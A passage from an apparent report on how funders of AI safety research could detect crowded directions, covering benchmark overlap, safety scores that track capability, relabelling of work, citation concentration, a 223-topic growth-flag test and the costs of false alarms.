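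The measure should also account for the size of each benchmark. Suppose a new benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 600 of which come from an older benchmark of 20,000. The shared prompts make up 60% of the new benchmark but only 3% of the old one. A funder considering the new benchmark needs the 60% figure.

The system in *SafetyFlow* produced more than 20,000 test prompts in four days. If others adopt such tools, the number of benchmarks could grow quickly without any new researchers. Automation could then trigger a warning based on the number of benchmarks as easily as one based on the number of grant applications.

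The names of measures are a poor guide to whether benchmarks overlap. Solanke found that benchmarks often use the same name for different measures. A "safety score" rewards never revealing forbidden information in one benchmark, but is a weighted score for medical safety in another. Sometimes one set of test runs also produces several measures with different names. Comparing abstracts could therefore match benchmarks that measure different things and miss ones that measure the same thing.

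Probably the most useful way for a funder to compare benchmarks is by the scores that models receive on them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies two ideas from psychological testing to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same quality give similar results, and discriminant validity means that those results differ from the results of tests of other qualities. If a new benchmark ranks 30 models in exactly the same order as an old one, it probably adds little, even if the two share no prompts. This comparison requires running the same models on both benchmarks, so it works for finished benchmarks but not for proposals.

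### When safety scores follow capability

This direction has its own test for relabelling, which is to check the discriminant validity of safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether scores on these benchmarks merely follow general capability across models. If they do, a researcher can improve a model's general capability, report the higher safety score and call the result safety research. Bennion and colleagues call this kind of misrepresentation "safetywashing".

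To run such a test, a funder can rank a set of models by general capability and by safety score, then calculate the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In this invented example, rank 6 means most capable or safest.

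| Capability rank | Rank on benchmark A | Rank on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |

For A, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94. For B, they add up to 36, so ρ ≈ −0.03. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, so scores on A would probably rise without a safety grant, while scores on B might not.

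Correlation with general ability is the wrong test for dangerous-capability evaluations. A model's score on a simulated network attack should rise with its general ability, and a low correlation might mean that the evaluation was faulty. For benchmarks of safe behaviour, even a high correlation doesn't prove that capability produces the safety, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training.

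Small samples add to the uncertainty. With 20 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77. Models from one company often share data and training methods, so the real interval is wider.

A funder also can't judge a particular project from a correlation across models, but can check the project separately. Suppose a model's score on a safety benchmark usually rises by two points for each point of general capability. A team reports a method that raises the safety score by seven points and capability by three. Six of those seven points would be expected from the capability gain, which leaves one for the method itself. If another team raised the safety score by five points and left capability unchanged, its smaller gain would be better evidence of safety work. Applicants could report both numbers with almost no extra work, because most of them already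 run capability tests.

Later studies reflect the same concern in how they count papers. *Whose Safety?* puts general improvements in reliability in a separate class from safety. Of 1,882 papers that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had classified as safety in an earlier study, *Whose Safety?* classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning, and nearly all the rest as ethics.

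### Who is writing the new papers

The conference dataset shows more safety papers from people with no ties to the safety community, as one would expect if researchers were relabelling other work as safety. In 2019, five of nine accepted safety papers were linked to a tracked safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

The 2019 share is an unreliable starting point because it comes from only nine papers, and its 95% interval runs from 27% to 81%. But the share still falls without 2019. The dataset's makers found a tie in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could check across all years. That leaves about 445 of 1,340, or a third, for 2020 to 2025, so the share seems to have halved.

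Researchers new to safety could explain this, since the spread of language models gave people with no connection to the tracked organisations more reason to study it. Relabelling would have the same effect. A group that had always worked on robust classifiers could start describing that work as safety research, and the language model that sorted the papers was given only their titles and abstracts.

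The list of tracked organisations may also have fallen behind. The keyword dataset shows a record 24 new safety organisations in 2024, and many new ones have five people or fewer. Some older organisations have changed their names, including Open Philanthropy and the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A list without the new names would miss papers that credit them.

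Under all three explanations, more papers would have no recorded tie, so the falling share alone isn't enough to tell them apart. If a third of the 2026 papers had a tie, that would be 318 papers, and the list's makers would have missed 168 of them (53%), far more than the tenth they estimate. An outdated list therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall, unless that estimate leaves out organisations they never thought to include.

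The authors' earlier work would provide better evidence.

| Explanation | What the authors' earlier papers would show | Effect of updating the list |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine newcomers | Other questions, perhaps with the same methods | Little change |
| Relabelled work | Nearly the same work without the safety vocabulary | Little change |
| Outdated list | Earlier safety work, or a job at a newer organisation | The share with a tie rises |

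A funder could check a random sample of 100 of the 804 papers without a recorded tie. That would be enough to estimate each explanation's share to within about ten percentage points. The funder could first sort the sampled papers by comparing abstracts, as described for nanotechnology, and then have a person read the close cases.

These figures cover safety research as a whole. The dataset labels each paper by topic and organisation, so anyone could repeat the calculation for evaluations alone, but 55 papers over eight years would give only a rough answer. Evaluations may well differ from other safety research, because testing a company's unreleased model requires access that most newcomers don't have.

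### The five signals in late 2026

Citation concentration is the signal closest to being usable. Solanke puts only seven of the 195 benchmarks in the top tier, which is for community standards or highly cited benchmarks. One benchmark, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations although it remains a preprint. The catalogue includes citation information, so a funder could calculate the top 1% share of citations and the Gini coefficient. Interpreting them would be harder, since there are few other directions of similar size and age to compare with.

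Citations are also concentrated in a few institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, dividing the credit for joint papers. The companies wrote 30% of the papers on generative AI but received 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

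A single paper can change a company's citation total. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which would raise the company's total from 17,709 to over 30,000. Concentration by institution also differs from concentration by paper, since a company's citations could come from one famous paper or from fifty useful ones.

| Signal | Reading for safety evaluations | What a funder would need |
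|---|---|---|
| Topic share | Benchmarks rose sharply in 2023, then fell relative to safety preprints | Yearly preprint counts, including benchmark tracks |
| Near-duplicate rate | Cannot be computed for the whole direction | Prompts from every benchmark, or scores for the same models |
| Novelty per paper | Cannot be computed | Embeddings of evaluation papers, corrected for the number of earlier ones |
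| Citation concentration | High by institution, unknown by paper | Citations per paper and comparison directions |
| Relabelling | Cannot be computed | A sample of authors' earlier work, and capability scores beside safety scores |

There is no clear acknowledgement date either. Solanke comes closest to providing one by arguing that the field suffers from "fragmentation rather than scarcity", but the complaint is mainly about incompatible measures and poor upkeep. The code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks had gone stale, so a grant to maintain a good existing benchmark could be worth more than a grant to create a new one. New benchmarks would then be oversubscribed, even though more money could still be put to good use in evaluations as a whole.

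## How much warning each signal gave and how often it would be wrong

Four of the six surges have a lead time. Safety evaluations lack one because nobody has clearly declared them crowded, and nanotechnology lacks both dates. In the table, "none" means the signal never crossed its threshold, and a dash means the data are missing. Novelty, citation concentration and relabelling have no columns because they would be blank in every row.

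| Surge | Programme start | Count alarm | Share alarm | Near-duplicate alarm | Acknowledgement | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | February 2019 | Between January 2018 and January 2020 | – | – | February 2019 | 13 months to minus 11 months |
| ELK prize | January 2022 | – | – | Early 2022 | Early 2022 | Zero |
| Sparse autoencoders | No single programme | January 2026 | None | – | March 2025 | Minus 10 months |
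| Nanotechnology | 2000 | – | – | – | – | – |
| COVID-19 (hydroxychloroquine) | March 2020 | By 9 April 2020 | None | – | 21 April to 6 July 2020 | 12 to 88 days |
| Safety evaluations | 2023 | January 2024 | None | – | – | – |

Several entries don't strictly follow the alarm rules. There was no other contest to compare with the Alignment Research Center's, so its near-duplicate date is when the organisers sorted the proposals. The evaluations alarm is based on fewer benchmarks than the required minimum, and the sparse autoencoder row is based on a count of all interpretability papers.

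Only COVID-19 has a lead time that is positive on every plausible choice of dates, and at worst it is 12 days.

### Money, data and results

Getting data quickly helped more than using any particular signal. Registries listed COVID-19 trials before the trials enrolled anyone, and the ELK organisers had every proposal within weeks. Yearly paper counts came too late to give warning for sparse autoencoders, and possibly for adversarial examples.

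Topic share gave no warning in any of the three surges with usable figures. It stayed below its threshold because the pool was growing nearly as fast as the direction, or faster.

In nanotechnology and the ELK contest, funding came before the rush of work. A funder whose own call starts the rush can learn little from papers published before it, and has to examine the applications. DARPA and most of the governments that paid for safety evaluations began funding after papers or benchmarks had multiplied, so they could have seen the warning by counting them. Companies probably paid for most of the work on sparse autoencoders, without a public call. In the pandemic, funding and trials arrived together.

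The alarms are hard to judge by what happened afterwards. Hydroxychloroquine didn't work, and image classifiers remain easy to fool, but sparse autoencoders remained modestly useful and interpretability research kept producing new tools. The January 2026 alarm came too late to warn about sparse autoencoders, and it may have been false as a warning about interpretability in general.

Four lead times can't give an error rate, which requires a sample that includes ordinary topics.

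### A test on 223 topics

The closest published test is in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, where Rasul Khanbayov and Hasan Kurban tracked topics through 80,814 papers from five AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They flagged a topic if it met four criteria:

- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its yearly count had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
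- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They fixed these thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, then applied them to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. A flag counted as correct if the topic's yearly paper count at least tripled at some point from 2023 to 2025.

| | Tripled | Did not triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
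| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The test flagged 71 topics, of which 19 tripled, so its precision was 27%. It flagged 19 of the 30 topics that tripled, so its recall was 63%. Since 13.5% of all topics tripled, a flagged topic was about twice as likely to triple as one picked at random, but nearly three in four flags were wrong. These figures are imprecise because there were so few topics. The 95% intervals are about 18% to 38% for precision and 46% to 78% for recall.

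Some of the errors are less serious than they look. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, was a false alarm because it levelled off at 2.5 times its 2022 count, short of 3 times. A funder might not care much about that difference. Contrastive learning peaked at 2.1 times and offline reinforcement learning at 1.6.

The misses are more worrying for an alignment funder, because one of them was interpretability. It grew 4.4-fold but failed the recency criterion because it had been in the dataset since before 2020. Dropping that criterion would catch old topics that revive, but would also cause more false alarms.

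The test was also only partly blind, because Khanbayov and Kurban took the thresholds from early data but chose what to measure after looking at five past surges. Two of these, large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of representing three-dimensional scenes), took off after 2022. Precision could well be lower on topics that nobody has looked at yet. Khanbayov and Kurban call the method a screening heuristic and note that they have tried it on only one field and one split of the data.

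The test's main weakness is that it predicts growth, and a growing topic may still have plenty of room. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, a 2.27-fold rise, so a topic that tripled over the same period raised its share by only about a third. Khanbayov and Kurban also offer the criteria to researchers as a guide to which topics to enter. If many researchers followed it, the flag would help cause the crowding that a funder wanted it to detect.

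Mechanistic interpretability had 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, when it passed all four criteria. It might also have passed on the 2023 figures, if there had been five or fewer papers in 2022 and the 2023 papers had covered three conferences. That flag would have come more than a year before Google DeepMind's team wrote that the field was overinvested in sparse autoencoders. But a sensible reader who saw a topic flagged with 13 papers would have concluded that it needed more people.

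An invented example suggests how little a growth flag may reveal about crowding. Suppose a third of topics that triple become crowded, and a tenth of those that don't. Across all 223 topics, the chance of crowding would be about 13%. Among flagged topics it would be

0.27 × 0.33 + 0.73 × 0.10 ≈ 16%

So even a flag that doubles the chance of growth would raise the chance of crowding by only three percentage points.

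No choice of thresholds would catch every surge. *BackTrend* (2026) checked 25 mature research topics for an early sign, meaning a little-noticed direction that grew exponentially between 2019 and 2023 and then became more prominent within the topic in 2024. Seven of the topics had no such sign, though most of those seven were growing, about two-thirds of them by at least a quarter. A topic can lack an early sign because it matured by joining sub-areas that were already well known, because its growth came from papers outside the collection being searched, or because it has too few papers for yearly changes to stand out from noise.

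### Combining signals

If single signals are this unreliable, a funder might hope to do better by combining them. Suppose that three signals are independent, and that each misfires on 20% of healthy directions. The chance that at least one misfires is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

and the chance that at least two do is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

A funder who acts on any alarm will therefore suspect half of all healthy directions, while one who waits for two alarms will suspect a tenth but miss more of the crowded ones. The table assumes that 20% of all directions are crowded and that each signal detects 60% of those. The assumed false-alarm and detection rates are both slightly lower than those of Khanbayov and Kurban's test, which wrongly flagged 27% of the topics that did not triple.

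| Rule for acting | Healthy directions flagged | Crowded directions flagged | Chance that a flagged direction is crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen signal fires | 20% | 60% | 43% |
| At least one of three fires | 49% | 94% | 32% |
| At least two of three fire | 10% | 65% | 61% |
| All three fire | 0.8% | 22% | 87% |

The last row assumes that the five signals are independent, but they aren't, because several of them respond to the number of papers. Suppose a direction starts with 200 papers and keeps a constant share of the five conferences while they grow 2.27-fold, which brings it to 453. Under the earlier formulas, with one pair in 1,000 matching by chance and ten effective dimensions, its near-duplicate rate would rise from 18% to 36% and its novelty per paper would fall by about 15%. Citation concentration also tends to rise in larger fields. Three signals would therefore shift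 towards indicating crowding at the same time, even though the papers were no more alike than before.

Suppose that in one round out of ten the whole field booms and all three signals fire in every direction, crowded or not. In the other rounds the signals fire independently, at rates that keep each signal's overall rate at 20% in healthy directions and 60% in crowded ones. All three would then fire in 10% of healthy directions, up from 0.8%. The chance that a direction with three alarms is crowded would drop from 87% to 39%, while the chance for a direction with at least two would drop only from 61% to 54%. Three alarms would then be weaker evidence of crowding than at least two, because three would usually mean that the whole field was booming.

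Like a boom, gaps in a database can cause false alarms. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104,482 papers from 22 AI conferences, including 264 from the core machine learning conferences for 2020 and 4,703 for 2021. Khanbayov and Kurban found 3,665 papers for 2020 at three of those conferences, so most of the jump must come from missing records. Nearly any machine learning topic would have set off the count alarm in 2021. The same collection shrinks from 25,538 papers in 2024 to 18,145 in 2025, which could hide a surge. Xue and colleagues report that safety and robustness have the steepest growth curves of the topics they track. Before using those curves to set an alarm, a funder would need to know which conferences and years were complete.

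Comparing samples of equal size, as described for near-duplicates and novelty, removes much of the shared dependence. A funder can also count how often two or three signals fired together in directions it believes were healthy, and use that figure instead of multiplying error rates. This needs a few dozen directions and several years of records, and few alignment funders will have both.

Adding a signal from a different kind of source probably helps more. One such signal is researchers repeating a published mistake, as designers of defences against adversarial examples did. A growing body of papers doesn't by itself cause this. The signal's weakness is that a larger field gives testers more failures to choose from.

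### What happens when applicants know the signals

All the error rates so far assume that applicants won't change their behavior. But if a funder announces that it will cut crowded directions, applicants working in them benefit from appearing to work on something else. The best-studied precedent involves citations.

Italy reformed its university system in 2010 and then made promotion depend partly on bibliometric thresholds. Candidates in the sciences had to pass two of three thresholds, which covered articles, citations and the h-index (the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each). Self-citations counted. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, measured the share of a country's citations that came from papers with an author in the same country. This share includes citations between colleagues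 in that country as well as self-citations.

Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's share rose by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.2 in ten other rich countries. Between 2008 and 2016, it rose by 8.3 points, compared with 3.6. Italy moved from sixth to second among the eleven countries. International collaboration can also raise this share, since a joint paper counts as domestic for every country involved, but Baccini and colleagues considered other explanations and concluded that the pattern strongly suggested strategic citing.

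Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) found a smaller change in a stricter study, *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*. They followed more than 15,000 Italian professors, counted only citations to a professor's own papers, and adjusted for differences such as how much each had published. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average. The increase appeared in every discipline and varied with how much a professor stood to gain. They note that some of the increase may be legitimate, because people who know that citations count may take more care to credit their own relevant work.

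Very few of the professors were extreme outliers. If a handful of people had distorted the citations, a funder could correct the signal by removing them. When nearly everyone shifts slightly, removing outliers doesn't help, and a threshold set before the shift will be wrong for the whole field.

Signals based on text can change much faster, though the evidence comes from a change the funder demanded. In 2025 the NIH told staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from awards that did not support such activities. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 5,461 continuing awards whose summaries had contained at least one term from a later screening list. A year later, 39.7% of the summaries contained none of those terms, compared with 0.08% in the previous year.

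The NIH also uses software to sort awards into spending categories by their text. Among continuing projects in its minority health research category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with 15.7% of those whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The projects that dropped out kept their funding, so the apparent decline in the category's total was partly a change of wording. But when reviewers compared 70 pairs of old and new summaries, they judged that the edits had recast an aim or another part of the study in 49. The text alone can't show whether the laboratory work changed too.

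When a funder measures topic share, a direction can lose much of its apparent size in a single round. *Science under Threat* (2026) suggests that researchers' response to disfavoured words can extend from the abstract to the full text. US economists' use of such words fell relative to that of British economists after 2025. Full-text estimates for the papers that used the words most densely also suggest a relative decline, although most of those estimates are imprecise.

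Signals can also drift when nobody is trying to game them. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated how much of each grant abstract a language model had modified, using proposals from two US universities and all public awards from the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They then measured how much each abstract differed from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts with heavy model use ranked four to five percentile points lower on distinctiveness than those with light use, even among proposals by the same investigator.

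More use of language models could therefore make a direction look less novel, and may actually make it so. Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before these tools were common, and found that this hardly changed their average distinctiveness. That suggests the later convergence is in the ideas and not just the style, though we can't tell from the study whether the models caused it. At the NIH, heavier use was associated with a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding, so applicants there have a reason to keep using them.

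The rewriting result is also some evidence about which signals are hard to game. A keyword count is the easiest to game, since an applicant can leave a word out. Embeddings are harder, because rephrasing the same project barely changed its average distance from earlier work. But that average covers a whole year of awards, and rewording might have more effect on a near-duplicate check, which uses only the closest match.

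Citation concentration is harder still for one applicant to move. Changing the figure for a whole direction takes many people and several years, and each of them gains little from it. Organised groups can do it, but they leave traces. Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023), in *Quantitative research assessment*, note that an author's citations normally come from many people, whereas a handful may supply more than half in a citation ring. They also consider total citations harder to manipulate than the h-index, and suggest dividing total citations by h². This ratio averages about 4. A researcher with an h-index of 10 and 150 citations would have a ratio of 1.5, which suggests that someone has targeted citations at the papers that raise the index.

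Independent re-testing is probably the hardest signal to game, because better wording can't make a broken defence work. It is also the slowest and most expensive. The cheap signals give the most warning, but applicants can change most of them in an afternoon. A funder can keep the signals reliable for longer by fixing its thresholds in advance and not publishing them until the round is over.

Once applicants know the signals, they stop using the vocabulary of a direction the funder penalises, so the warning for that direction comes late or never. They also adopt the vocabulary of directions the funder favours, which can cause false alarms there.

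### What a wrong alarm costs

A false alarm may lead a funder to starve a direction that is still maturing. A late one lets it go on paying for work that adds little. Let p be the chance that the direction is crowded, F the cost of acting if it is healthy, and L the loss avoided by acting if it is crowded. Acting is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + L)

Suppose a funder spends $10 million a year on a direction. If the direction is crowded, assume the money does half as much good there as it would elsewhere, so waiting another year loses the equivalent of $5 million. If the direction is healthy and the funder withdraws, assume the loss is equivalent to $5 million in the first year and another $10 million while laboratories rehire and retrain people. The funder could instead hold back part of the next round, which would lose less if the direction is healthy but also save less if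 it is crowded.

| Response | Cost if healthy (F) | Loss avoided if crowded (L) | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw completely | $15 million | $5 million | 75% |
| Hold back part of the next round | $1 million | $2 million | 33% |

If the signals are independent, three alarms (87%) would justify withdrawing, but two (61%) would not. If booms sometimes set off all the signals together, no rule in the earlier table gets above 54%, so the funder should never withdraw on these signals alone. It could still hold back part of a funding round after two alarms, or even one.

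The thresholds depend heavily on how long a mistake would last. If nothing else would make the funder reconsider for three years, withdrawing from a crowded direction avoids $15 million of losses instead of $5 million, and the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. A funder that signs five-year commitments therefore has to shorten them or act on weaker evidence than a funder that reviews its directions every few months and can wait.

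More information may be worth buying first. At p = 54%, holding back part of the round has an expected cost of about $2.1 million:

0.46 × $1 million + 0.54 × $3 million ≈ $2.1 million

Holding back would still leave $3 million of the $5 million loss. A perfect test would remove the whole expected cost, so it would be worth up to $2.1 million. The re-test of thirteen adversarial defences took four specialists two months, which would cost about $100,000 if each earned $150,000 a year. At that price, even a fairly unreliable re-test could save more than it costs in directions where results can be checked.

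Funders may find it hard to learn from false alarms. If a large funder withdraws from a healthy direction, researchers leave, fewer papers appear, and the direction looks exhausted, as if the alarm had been right. Nobody sees the work that would have followed. When an alarm comes late, however, the funder can see the weak papers that were published in the meantime. A funder that adjusts its thresholds only after mistakes it can see will therefore gradually make them too sensitive. To measure how often its alarms are false, it would have to keep funding some flagged directions, ideally chosen at random, and compare them a few years later with those it stopped funding.
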